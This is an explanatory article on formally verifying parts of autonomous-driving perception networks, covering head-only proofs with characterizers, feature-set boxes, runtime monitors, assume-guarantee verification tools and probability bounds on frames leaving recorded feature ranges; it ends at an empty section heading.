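# Partial and compositional verification of perception pipelines

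## What is a perception pipeline, and why verify only part of it?

A perception pipeline is the chain of sensors, neural networks and ordinary software that turns a vehicle's raw sensor data into a description of the scene. Software called a planner then uses this description to choose the vehicle's actions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as required for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only examples. Some tools can do this for neural networks, but perception networks are hard to verify because they are large and nobody can write down exactly which images they have to handle. Researchers therefore often prove something about one part of the pipeline and make assumptions about the rest. How useful such a partial proof is depends heavily on those assumptions.

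### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. A front camera sends the software each frame as a grid of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. The backbone, the large early part of a neural network, converts this grid into features, which are intermediate numbers that carry information about edges, surfaces and objects as a result of training. Smaller parts of the network, called heads, convert the features into outputs that a programmer can use, such as a box around the van ahead, the label "van", and sometimes a distance.

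To locate the van on the road, tracking software matches the van's box in the image to boxes from earlier frames and uses the camera's calibration to estimate the van's range, its lateral extent and the time to collision. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on where to direct a detector's computation, calls this estimation step a "lift". The planner comes last. In the simplest case, it is a controller that brakes when the time to collision drops below a threshold.

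Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, and a stationary van is 21 metres ahead. The car would reach the van in 1.5 seconds, so a controller that brakes when this time is below 1.6 seconds would brake. If the head estimates the distance as 28 metres, the same controller calculates 2 seconds and waits. If the detector misses the van, the controller has no distance to use. Many other errors are harmless. For example, a wrong label on a parked car two lanes away doesn't affect braking. *Check Your Blind Spots* makes the general point that scenes can differ in many detections and still lead to the same action, while missing a single object can change the action.

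Some pipelines skip the intermediate stages. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) call this direct perception, where one network maps the image straight to a quantity such as the next waypoint, and they call the arrangement above mediated perception. They studied a direct perception network that Audi developed.

### What a verifier proves

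Treat the network as a function f that maps an image x to an output f(x). Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the problem in its usual form. Given a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of outputs, decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If the tool shows that none exists, the property holds over all of X. If it finds one, the engineer gets a concrete input on which the network fails.

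A test, by contrast, checks only one input. If each of the 8,112 values in a small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels can rise by one brightness step, fall by one, or stay the same, there are already about 10^3870 possible images, which a person could hardly tell apart. Testing them all is infeasible, but a proof covers the whole set at once. The most common choice of X is a set like this, containing every image within a small distance of a recorded picture. A classifier is locally robust at that picture if its answer is correct for every image in the set.

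A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which is inconvenient but safe. Unsoundness is dangerous because a false proof can lead practitioners to believe that an unsafe model is certifiably safe, as *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) warns.

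Verifiers have bugs, like other software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of thirteen tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the main track. Most of these errors were invalid counterexamples from faulty code in one unfinished tool, rather than false proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances and received one penalty. Even a correct proof may be about a slightly idealised network, because many verification algorithms model the network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones.

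The tools fall into two broad families, and the best ones borrow from both. Exact solvers exploit the shape of the ReLU, the most common building block, which outputs max(0, x). On either side of zero a ReLU is linear, so the whole network becomes linear once every ReLU has a side. SMT solvers (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) search through these choices of side, use linear arithmetic to rule out impossible combinations, and can record each contradiction so as not to repeat it. Mixed-integer programming turns the same choice into a 0-or-1 variable. If x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

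y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1,

force y to equal max(0, x), and a general-purpose optimiser does the rest. Both methods are complete. Both can also take exponential time, since k undecided ReLUs allow up to 2^k combinations, and the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. It pushes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer and checks whether the final range satisfies ψ. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels, z equals 2x₁ and lies in [−2, 2]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, but it doesn't track that they depend on the same inputs, so it gives [−4, 4] for z. It would return "unknown" for the true property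 z < 3. The CROWN method keeps linear expressions in the original inputs, so it finds the exact range here, though its bounds on real networks are usually loose too.

Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases, such as a given ReLU being on or off, and computing new bounds for each case. This makes verification complete again, but the worst case is again exponential. The best performers in the 2026 competition combine branch-and-bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors, and α,β-CROWN still switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

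### Size, and the missing formula

Parameter count is a poor guide to which perception networks these tools can handle. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for perturbations that ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. On three traffic-sign classifiers, each with fewer than two million parameters, it proved none of 45 properties, found counterexamples for 36 and left nine unresolved. The comparison is rough because the architectures and perturbation sizes differ.

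How much the neurons' values can vary over the input set X matters more. If X is tiny, most ReLU inputs stay on one side of zero and the bounds stay tight. As X grows, more of them can cross zero, the bounds loosen, and the verifier has more cases to split. Memory is also a limit. A single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier allocates any of its own matrices.

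The competition's object-detection benchmark, based on the YOLO detector, is the closest of these to the braking example. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties, each of which requires that the detector still finds the same object with at least one box after any small change to the image. This is real progress, but the benchmark replaces YOLO's backbone with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels, so the detector would be of little use in a car. Each proof also covers only small changes to one image, while an emergency braking system has to cope with vans that appear in no recorded image.

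A faster verifier would not remove that last difficulty, because someone still has to define X. Defining X is easier for ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so "the other aircraft is far away" becomes an inequality on one number. Three tools in the 2026 competition settled all 186 of its properties.

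Cheng and colleagues use the example of a requirement that the network never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right. A person can tell from an image whether the road bends, but nobody can write the condition as constraints on pixel values, because the same bend appears in endless combinations of brightness, shadow, lane paint and traffic. So although the set X exists in some sense, there is no formula for it to give to the solver.

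Letting X contain every possible image, with each pixel value ranging freely over [0, 1], does not solve the problem. It drops the condition about the bend, and a good network should violate the remaining requirement, "never suggest steering strongly to the left", on a left-hand bend. Even if a reliable test for right-hand bends were available and the solver considered only images that pass it, the problem would remain, because nearly everything in X is noise or something else that no lens would produce, and training put little constraint on what the network does there. An image with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels per colour can take 256^3,000,000 forms, a number with more than seven million digits, while a camera running at 30 frames a second for a century would record fewer than 10^11 frames.

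A solver looks for failures anywhere in the input range it is given. According to Cheng and colleagues, when that range covers all pixel values, verification always yields counterexamples that experts reject as too remote from practice, such as images without texture. These counterexamples are mathematically valid, but an engineer learns nothing from them about whether the network is safe on roads. Local robustness avoids this problem by considering only inputs close to real images, but it doesn't address bends, vans or any other meaningful feature of a scene.

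### Proving something smaller

Both obstacles are worst at the pixels, so one response is to move the proof away from them. Choose a layer near the output, the cut layer, and write the network as

f = h∘g, that is, f(x) = h(g(x)),

where g is the backbone, which turns an image into features, and h is the head, which turns features into the output. The verifier now works only on h. It proves that ψ(h(z)) holds for every z in a feature set S, a set of values at the cut layer. If g(x) lies in S for every image x that the vehicle will meet, then ψ(f(x)) holds for all of those images, and nobody had to analyse g. The head is far smaller than the whole network, which can make an exact solver affordable, though the cost still depends on the head and on S. The condition "the road bends right" can move to the cut layer too, if a small classifier can recognise it from the features.

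Another strategy leaves the large network alone and adds a guard, a small component that limits or overrides the network's output. In the braking example, the guard might be a small network whose certified distance estimate caps the large network's error, or a conventional algorithm that checks lidar points for an obstacle the detector missed. The proof covers only the guard, so the large network can be opaque as long as the guard catches the errors that matter and its own inputs are trustworthy.

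The remaining strategy divides the system into modules and gives each a contract that states what the module may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) writes the basic check as M₁ ⊨ A → P, meaning that component M₁ satisfies property P under assumption A. Assumption A must then be established separately, usually from a neighbouring module's guarantee. The paper identifies finding suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge.

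*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a neural controller steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind, using a noisy reading of the car's position. A network verifier proves that whenever the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁ are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the controller's output differs from x₁ − 2x₀ by less than 1.25. A separate machine-checked proof shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road forever, provided that the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units.

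If a camera and a detection network replace the sensor, the proviso that it is "never off by more than 0.25 units" becomes the only description of the whole perception pipeline.

All three strategies give guarantees of this conditional form: if assumption A holds, property P holds. For the head, A is that the features of every relevant image fall inside S. For the guard, A covers its inputs and any errors it can't handle. For the contracts, A is every assumption that no module in the chain has been proved to satisfy. If A is false, P may still hold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A conditional guarantee can be correct but useless, because "if A then P" is true whenever A is false.

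An engineer can support A in three ways. The first is to prove it, for instance by computing bounds on everything the backbone can output. The second is to estimate how often A fails by sampling frames from the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and speeds the system is meant for. The third is to install a runtime monitor that checks A on each frame while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when the check fails.

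## What does a proof about the last layers show?

A proof about the head shows that no feature value in a chosen set S produces a dangerous output while a small classifier reports the condition of interest, such as a bend to the right. Extending this result to images requires two assumptions: that the classifier recognises the condition in every image where it holds, and that the backbone never produces features outside S. Cheng and colleagues, who applied the method to Audi's network, proved neither. They assumed the first, with a correction for the case where it fails, and proposed monitoring whether the second holds while the vehicle drives.

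### The method

The engineer picks a cut layer close to the output, which splits the network into the backbone g and the head h. In Cheng and colleagues' illustration, the cut is at the seventeenth layer, which has five neurons. The solver then has five unknowns instead of the millions it would have if it started from the image.

To define the condition, people label each training image according to whether the road bends strongly to the right. The engineer runs every image through the backbone, keeps the features at the cut layer, and trains a small network c, called the characterizer, to predict the labels from those features. For a feature vector z, c(z) = 1 if the characterizer predicts a strong right bend and c(z) = 0 otherwise. The method requires the characterizer to classify every training image correctly.

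The engineer also writes down a risk condition R, which is a set of linear inequalities that all hold when the output is dangerous, for instance when the next waypoint lies far to the left. The solver then searches for a feature vector z with

z ∈ S, c(z) = 1 and R(h(z)).

The head and the characterizer take the same z as input, so this is a single search through two small networks. If both consist of ReLUs and linear operations, an exact method such as mixed-integer programming can answer the question. The characterizer is needed only for this search, so it doesn't have to run in the car.

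### Why a proof about features can hold for images

In the paper's first lemma, S is the whole feature space, so each feature can have any real value. If no z satisfies both c(z) = 1 and R(h(z)), the network never gives a dangerous output on an image of a right bend.

To see why, suppose that it did, on some image x. Let z = g(x) be the image's features. The image shows a right bend, so a perfect characterizer gives c(z) = 1. The head maps z to the network's output, h(z) = f(x), so R(h(z)) also holds. But the solver has shown that no real vector z satisfies both conditions. This argument requires no knowledge of the backbone, because the backbone's output is always a vector of real numbers.

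The lemma is so general that it rarely helps. If the cut layer ends in a ReLU, for example, no feature can be negative, yet the solver must still rule out danger for negative values and for values in the billions.

The second lemma therefore lets S be smaller, as long as S contains g(x) for every possible input image x. The same argument holds, because the features of any offending image would lie in S, which the solver has already checked. An engineer can compute such a set by propagating bounds from the full range of pixel values. This set is safe to use but usually wide, partly because it has to include the features of pure noise.

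Both lemmas assume that a characterizer with no errors on the training images has no errors on any image, which Cheng and colleagues call perfect generalization. This is a strong assumption, since a large enough classifier can memorise its training labels. But the proof only requires the characterizer to report a bend whenever there is one. If it also reports bends on straight roads, the solver has more feature values to rule out and may fail to prove a true property, but it still can't prove a false one.

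### What changes when the feature set comes from driving data

When bound propagation gives a set that is too wide for the proof to succeed, Cheng and colleagues build S from the training images. They run each image through the backbone, record the smallest and largest value of each feature, and use the box formed by these ranges as S. If a feature ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 over the training set, the proof considers only values in that range.

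The solver's task has the same form as before, but the theorem is weaker because it covers only right-bend images whose features lie in S, whereas the second lemma covered all right-bend images. The next frame may produce features outside the recorded ranges, so Cheng and colleagues add a runtime monitor that compares each feature with its interval and warns if any value falls outside. They argue that engineers should want this check even without a proof, because an unusually high or low feature value can mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left its operational design domain.

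A recorded box can be too small, because a new road may produce features that no training image produced. It can also be too large, because it allows every combination of the recorded values, including combinations that never occurred together, and the solver may find its counterexample among these.

### An example with two features

Suppose the cut layer has two features, z₁ and z₂, and that both stayed between 0 and 1 in the recorded data. The head computes how strongly the car should steer to the left as

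y = ReLU(z₁ − z₂).

The characterizer reports a right bend when z₂ ≥ 0.6. On a right bend the car should not steer left, so the engineer tries to prove that y stays below some limit.

With the box alone, y is largest when z₁ is as large as possible and z₂ is as small as the characterizer allows, which is at (1, 0.6), where y = 0.4. The solver can therefore prove that y never reaches 0.5, but not that it never reaches 0.35, because (1, 0.6) is a counterexample.

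Perhaps no image has features near (1, 0.6). Suppose the engineer goes back to the recorded data and finds that z₁ − z₂ never exceeded 0.3. Adding this bound to S removes the corner that contained the counterexample. Now y is at most 0.3 everywhere in S, and the solver proves that y never reaches 0.35.

Neither set is enough to prove that y never reaches 0.2. Both contain the point (0.9, 0.6), where the characterizer detects a bend and y is 0.3. The solver can't determine whether a real road produces these features. If one does, the network has a fault; otherwise, S is still too large.

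Suppose the engineer keeps only the box, with its proof that y never reaches 0.5 on a right bend, and the car meets a right bend that the backbone maps to (0.9, 0.3). The head computes y = 0.6, and the car steers left more sharply than the theorem's limit. The theorem is still true, because it covers only feature values with z₂ ≥ 0.6 and here z₂ is 0.3. The characterizer would have missed this bend, and the monitor raises no alarm because 0.9 and 0.3 both lie between 0 and 1.

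The bound on z₁ − z₂ would have caught this case, since 0.9 − 0.3 is 0.6 and the recorded maximum is 0.3. This is partly because the steering output y in this example is simply the difference between the two features. The same bound would raise a false alarm on a sharp left-hand bend, where a large y is correct. In a real head, the output depends on many features through several layers, and a single recorded difference seldom determines it.

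The failure at (0.9, 0.3) is more likely than it may seem. The characterizer and the head use the same features, so if the backbone turns a right bend into features that resemble a left bend, the head tends to steer left and the characterizer tends to miss the bend. The frames the proof doesn't cover are therefore disproportionately those the network gets wrong.

### What the figure 1 − γ covers

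Cheng and colleagues accept that a real characterizer makes mistakes, and sort frames into four groups by what the image shows and what the characterizer outputs. Suppose that 5% of frames show a right bend and the characterizer misses 2% of those. The four groups then make up the following shares of all frames.

| | Right bend | No right bend |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer reports a bend | α = 0.049 | β |
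| Characterizer reports no bend | γ = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.95 − β |

The solver's proof covers the whole top row. The frames at the bottom right need no proof, because the requirement concerns only right bends. The remaining frames, whose share is γ, show a bend that the characterizer misses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the correctness claim holds with probability 1 − γ, which is 99.9% here.

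The 99.9% figure is correct for all frames, provided that the features stay inside S, but most of the frames it counts have no right bend, so the network could not have violated the requirement on them. Among the frames that do show a right bend, the proof covers α/(α + γ) = 0.049/0.05, or 98%. An engineer who wants to know how the car behaves on bends needs the 98% figure.

The difference between the two figures grows as the condition gets rarer. If a characterizer never reports a bend, no z satisfies c(z) = 1, so the solver "proves" every property immediately. With γ = 0.05, the claim still holds with probability 95%, although the proof covers no bends. For a condition that occurs in one frame in 100,000, the same useless characterizer would give a figure of 99.999%.

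The 98% is a per-frame rate, so it doesn't show how the misses are distributed across bends. Misses probably come in runs, because successive frames of one bend look much alike. A 2% miss rate could mean that the characterizer briefly misses every bend, or that it misses one bend in fifty from beginning to end. The second case is far worse for a car, but γ is the same in both. Estimating γ also requires labelled frames that were not used to train the characterizer.

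The paper's claim also requires that all the data points used to train the characterizer be safe. A footnote explains that when the characterizer misses a right bend in a training image, the network's output for that image must not satisfy the risk condition. An engineer can check this by running the network on the missed images. If the characterizer makes no training errors, this requirement holds automatically. The check covers only training images, so it gives no guarantee for a missed bend that the car meets later.

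### Results on the Audi network

Cheng and colleagues examined a network that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation. It served as a hot standby, running alongside the main system and ready to take over. The data came from one segment of the A9, a German motorway, and included different weather conditions and lanes. The layers near the output used only ReLUs and batch normalization, which is linear once training has finished, so the team could translate them exactly into a mixed-integer program.

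Using a feature set built from these data, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road.

The property that they failed to prove is the more useful one, because going straight on at a right-hand bend is a much more ordinary way to leave the lane than steering far left, which is a gross error. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the proof failed mainly because of the network itself. But the feature set may also have contained combinations that no road produces, like the corner (1, 0.6) in the example. Or the characterizer may have reported bends on roads that were nearly straight, where steering straight ahead is correct. A solver searches for such borderline points, so a property that separates two neighbouring outputs will be hard to prove with any characterizer that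 classifies even slightly too many roads as bends. The paper includes no counterexample that would help to decide between these explanations.

The team also found that the plain box was often too coarse, so in some cases they recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of adjacent neurons in the layer. This is the kind of bound that made the second property provable in the example. With five neurons, it adds four differences to the five intervals. Computing the differences takes a single array operation, so a monitor can check them on every frame. However, the order of neurons in a fully connected layer has no meaning, so adjacent neurons may be unrelated, and it is partly luck whether bounding their differences removes the problematic corners of the box.

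The method also cannot express every condition. Cheng and colleagues could not train a usable characterizer for traffic in the adjacent lanes; the classifier did about as well as a coin toss. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory of neural networks, which holds that a network that reduces a large input to a small output gradually discards information the output doesn't need. If a network is trained to find the next waypoint in its own lane, its last layers may keep too little information about the cars beside it for a characterizer to detect them.

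An engineer could cut the network earlier, where the features still contain more information about the scene. But this moves layers from the backbone into the head, so the solver has to analyse a larger network and cover a larger feature set. Proofs therefore take the least computation at late layers, where the fewest conditions can be stated.

Cheng and colleagues don't report the size of the verified head, the solver's running time, the miss rate of the right-bend characterizer or how often the monitor raised an alarm. The experiment therefore shows that an exact solver can prove a road-level property for the end of an industrial network, but gives no basis for estimating how often that property holds on the road.

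### Conditions written in words

Labelling images for every new condition is slow, and Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, replace the trained characterizer with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to give a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors. They fit a linear map with an offset, u = Mz + d, where z is the vector of features that the network under study computes for an image, so that u is as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. They measure how strongly a concept such as "wheels" is present by the cosine of the angle between u and the average CLIP vector of several captions that mention wheels.

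A developer can then write a requirement such as "if the network predicts a truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears". This requirement compares two cosines that involve the same u, so the length of u cancels and leaves a linear inequality in the features, which is convenient for a solver. The solver doesn't have to analyse CLIP's image network, and it can skip the backbone as before.

This removes the need for labels but changes what has to be taken on trust. The map from z to u fits the training images only on average, and the proof assumes that what CLIP identifies as "wheels" matches what a person would, an assumption Mangal and colleagues check statistically. Their demonstration uses a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, to sort photographs into ten object classes. It doesn't show whether captions can distinguish a strong right bend from a gentle one. Even if they can,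 the coin-toss problem remains, because no linear map can recover information that the features have lost.

### Proofs that start at the input

The methods so far assume that the backbone's features lie in S, but a solver can sometimes prove this. The proof treats a condition on an intermediate layer as a contract between the layers before it and the layers after it. Let A be a condition on the input, σ the condition on the intermediate layer and B the required property of the output. If the first layers satisfy A ⇒ σ and the remaining layers satisfy σ ⇒ B, the whole network satisfies A ⇒ B. The proof about the head establishes σ ⇒ B, while Cheng and colleagues left A ⇒ σ to the monitor.

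Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for σ among activation patterns, each of which specifies whether the ReLUs of some neurons in a layer are on or off. They run many inputs through the network, record which neurons are on, and train a decision tree to predict the output from these values. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern, and a solver then tries to prove that the pattern guarantees the predicted output.

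They tried this on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The solver Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove directly that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout a certain region of inputs. With a pattern at the fifth layer, proving σ ⇒ B took five minutes and proving A ⇒ σ took two. The pattern was hardly compact, however, because they had to fix the state of 48 of that layer's 50 neurons before σ ⇒ B could be proved.

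The direct proof of a second property, over a larger region, had not finished after 12 hours. No single pattern covered the region, so the team divided it into pieces and checked them in parallel. The first batch finished in an hour, and the longest of the remaining jobs took two hours and ten minutes.

The method achieved less on images. Gopinath and colleagues proved patterns for a small digit-recognition network with ten layers of ten ReLUs. For a more accurate digit network with convolutional layers, they tested the patterns on 5,000 held-out images but didn't prove any of them. *Prophecy* (2025), which presents the tool that grew out of this work, adds an initial investigation of large vision-language models.

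*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that can verify much larger networks. It cuts a network into two or more pieces and gives each piece to an existing verifier. The condition between two pieces is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and most of the work is finding a good box.

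CoVeNN's example is a small network whose two inputs lie in [−2, 2] and [−1, 1] and whose first output must exceed its second. Bound propagation through the first piece gives a box of [−5, 5] × [−10, 10] for the two neurons at the cut. This box is valid, but too wide for the proof of the second piece to succeed. CoVeNN then uses an optimiser to search for inputs that push the two neurons to their extremes, and the values it finds span only [−2, 2] × [−4, 4]. That box is too narrow, because the verifier finds inputs that produce values outside it. CoVeNN next tries a box in between, [−3, 3] × [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove this one either, but its attempt yields bounds that it can prove, [−4, 4] × [−7, 7]. With those bounds, the proof for the second piece succeeds, which completes the proof for the whole network.

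The failure of the sampled box matters for feature sets built from training data. An optimiser searching for extreme values in a tiny network still underestimated the range. Recorded drives contain only the scenes the car happened to meet, and nobody searched them for extremes. The comparison isn't exact, because the verifier covers every input in the stated range while a car meets only real scenes, but it shows why Cheng and colleagues could not treat the recorded box as proved.

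Splitting the network mainly saves memory. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT handled residual networks of up to nine blocks but ran out of memory at twelve. When CoVeNN passes a box to the next piece, the verifier no longer needs the details of the earlier layers. The box also loses the relations between neurons, so finding a tighter box matters. Of 140 properties of seven networks, NeuralSAT alone proved 14. CoVeNN with NeuralSAT as its verifier proved 45 using only the first, wide boxes and 95 after refining them.

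The largest network had 110 layers, about a million neurons and 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN split it into three pieces and proved 13 of its 20 properties. CoVeNN's margin over the other tools is partly due to the choice of benchmarks, since Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing verifiers could not solve. The network is still far larger than the ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons.

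These proofs leave no gap at the cut layer. If the underlying verifier is sound, every input in the stated set satisfies the property, and the features need no monitoring. But the stated set is again a small neighbourhood of one recorded image, because all 140 properties concern robustness to small pixel changes. CoVeNN needs a formula for the input set, and there is none for "the road bends to the right". Cheng and colleagues could state that condition because they gave up the proof about the backbone, so their proof does not begin at the pixels.

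Chains of this kind can also let an engineer reuse part of an old proof, including a proof about a head. When a monitor finds new feature values, the engineer has to enlarge S, and the old proof no longer covers all of it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) keeps the set that the original proof used at each layer. If the enlarged set's outputs a few layers later all fall within the old set for that layer, the rest of the old proof still applies.

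In their example, two inputs range over [−1, 1], and interval arithmetic bounds a neuron in the second layer by 12. The remaining layers are safe for any value up to 12. When the input range grows to [−1, 1.1], interval arithmetic gives a bound of 12.4, which is above 12, so the old proof seems not to apply. But an exact solver, which has to analyze only two layers, finds that the true maximum is 6.2, so the proof still holds.

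A similar check works after retraining. If an engineer fine-tunes the network slightly, the solver can check separately whether each new layer still maps the old set at its input into the old set at its output. These tests are independent, so they can run in parallel. On a one-tenth-scale vehicle that followed a lane by camera, Cheng and Yan found that re-proving a safety property took as little as 0.16% of the original solving time. Such a large saving in time makes it practical to enlarge S every time the monitor raises a justified alarm, though the engineer still has to decide how large S should be initially.

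## Which feature values should the proof cover?

A proof about the head covers only the feature values in S, so its usefulness depends on how the engineer chose S. S should contain the features of real images, be small enough for the proof to succeed, and correspond to roads, light and weather that someone can describe. Each of the four usual ways to build S falls short on at least one of these requirements.

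| Where S comes from | Do real images fall inside? | Is it tight enough for a proof? | What does it stand for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds computed from all pixel values | Always, by proof | Rarely | Every possible image, including noise |
| Features recorded on drives | Usually, if the new drive resembles the recorded ones | Often | Whatever those drives contained |
| Recorded features, widened for small image changes | Always, for images close to a recorded one | Less often than without widening | The recorded images and their near copies |
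| Images from a generative surrogate | Almost never exactly | For small networks, at a high computing cost | Stated physical conditions, as the surrogate draws them |

### Bounds computed from the pixels

Of the four methods, only bound propagation from the full range of pixel values proves that no image can have features outside S. A better verifier could tighten S, which is wide, but could not exclude the features of pure noise, because the full pixel range includes noise images.

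Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) show in *VeriFlow* how restricting the inputs changes the counterexamples. They trained a small classifier on handwritten digits of 10 by 10 pixels and used a solver to check whether the classifier was always confident when it answered "7" or "8". When the solver could choose any pixel values, it returned noise that resembled no digit. When it was restricted to images that were typical according to a generative model, it returned recognisable sevens and eights. The classifier violated the property both times, but an engineer can learn which inputs to worry about only from the recognisable digits.

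### How often does a new frame leave a recorded box?

A box around recorded features excludes most of the noise, but a new frame's features may fall outside it. A short counting argument gives an upper bound on how often this happens.

Suppose the box comes from n frames with d features each. Assume that these frames and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the n + 1 frames could have arrived is equally likely. The new frame leaves the box only if one of its features is larger than in all n recorded frames, or smaller than in all of them. For each feature, at most one of the n + 1 frames can hold the outright maximum and at most one the outright minimum. So at most 2d of the n + 1 frames hold any such record, and the new frame is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Therefore

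P(the new frame leaves the box) ≤ 2d/(n + 1).

With n = 10,000 frames and d = 64 features, the bound is 128/10,001, or about 1.3%. If the cut layer ends in a ReLU and every feature was zero in at least one recorded frame, no new frame can have a feature value below the box, so the bound halves to 0.64%.

The argument holds for any network and any distribution of features. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error rates to predictions, uses the same kind of counting. However, the 1.3% is an average over all the boxes the engineer might have recorded, so the rate for a particular box can be higher. 1.3% is also high for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 128 million frames.

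Adding constraints to tighten the box raises the bound, because each constraint is another record that the new frame can break. If the engineer also limits the 63 differences between adjacent features from above and below, this adds 126 records and raises the bound to 2.5%. This assumes that the engineer chose the differences before looking at the frames. In the two-feature example, the engineer added the limit on z₁ − z₂ only after seeing a counterexample, so that limit would need to be checked on new frames.

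Using a separate box for each cluster of recorded features is tighter still. If the features lie in two clusters, one near (0.2, 0.2) and one near (0.8, 0.8), a single box also contains (0.8, 0.2), where nothing was recorded. Two small boxes, one per cluster, leave that point out. But ten clusters have ten times as many minimums and maximums that a new frame could fall outside, and the bound for 64 features rises to 12.8%. That bound holds only if the rule for assigning frames to clusters doesn't depend on the frames being counted.

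The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains every recorded point. A new frame falls outside it whenever adding that frame would create a new corner. Few points are corners in two dimensions, but with 64 independent, normally distributed features, nearly all of 10,000 points would be, so nearly every new frame would fall outside. Fewer would with real features, which are correlated, but an engineer still can't assume that the hull will contain the next image.

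### Why 10,000 frames from one drive are not 10,000 samples

Video frames are not exchangeable. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames cover less than six minutes of driving. The sun, the road surface and the dirt on the lens hardly change in that time, so a feature that responds to brightness might stay in a narrow band for the whole recording and leave it on the first frame of an evening drive. The 1.3% figure would hold for a frame picked at random from the same six minutes, but not necessarily for frames from other drives.

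The argument still works if the engineer counts drives instead of frames. Suppose N recorded drives and one new drive are exchangeable. For each feature, at most one of the N + 1 drives contains the outright maximum and at most one the outright minimum, so the probability that the new drive ever leaves the box is at most 2d/(N + 1). If the 10,000 frames came from 200 drives of 50 frames each, the bound is 128/201, or 64%. The actual probability may be much lower, but the counting argument can't show that. Recording more drives lowers the bound, but recording each drive for longer doesn't.

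The drives must also resemble future drives. Cheng and colleagues took their data from one segment of a motorway. For a car on another road, all of that data counts as a single sample of a road, so N = 1 and the formula gives d, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

### Widening the recorded features

Some frames fall outside the box for trivial reasons, such as a slight change in the light. To handle these, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) replaces each recorded feature value with an interval. The engineer picks a size Δ and lets every pixel of a training image change by up to Δ. Bound propagation then gives lower and upper limits for each feature over all these changed images. If a feature was 0.60 on the original image, its interval might be [0.52, 0.71]. The new box contains the intervals from all the training images.

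Unlike a plain recorded box, this box is certain to contain the features of any image whose pixels are all within Δ of those of a training image. A proof about the head over this box therefore needs no assumption about the backbone for such images. It covers the neighbourhoods of all the training images at once, whereas a local robustness proof covers only one. For every other image, the 2d/(n + 1) bound still applies, since widening a box can only let more frames in.

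The changes can also start at an intermediate layer instead of the pixels. This leaves fewer layers between the change and the cut layer, so the bounds are tighter, but Δ no longer describes anything visible in an image.

Cheng tested widening on a laboratory race track, with a network that computed waypoints from images. Widening cut the share of ordinary frames that fell outside the set from 0.62% to 0.125%. The set still excluded about as many abnormal frames, which showed darkness, a construction site or ice on the track. Some other sets excluded no ordinary frames but also few abnormal ones, as happens when a set is too wide. Cheng used the sets for monitoring rather than for proofs about a head, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder the wider box makes the proof.

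Neither Δ nor a recorded range corresponds to anything a safety engineer would write in a requirement. If the proof only allows each pixel to change by at most Δ, it doesn't cover driving the same road an hour later, when the shadows have moved.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

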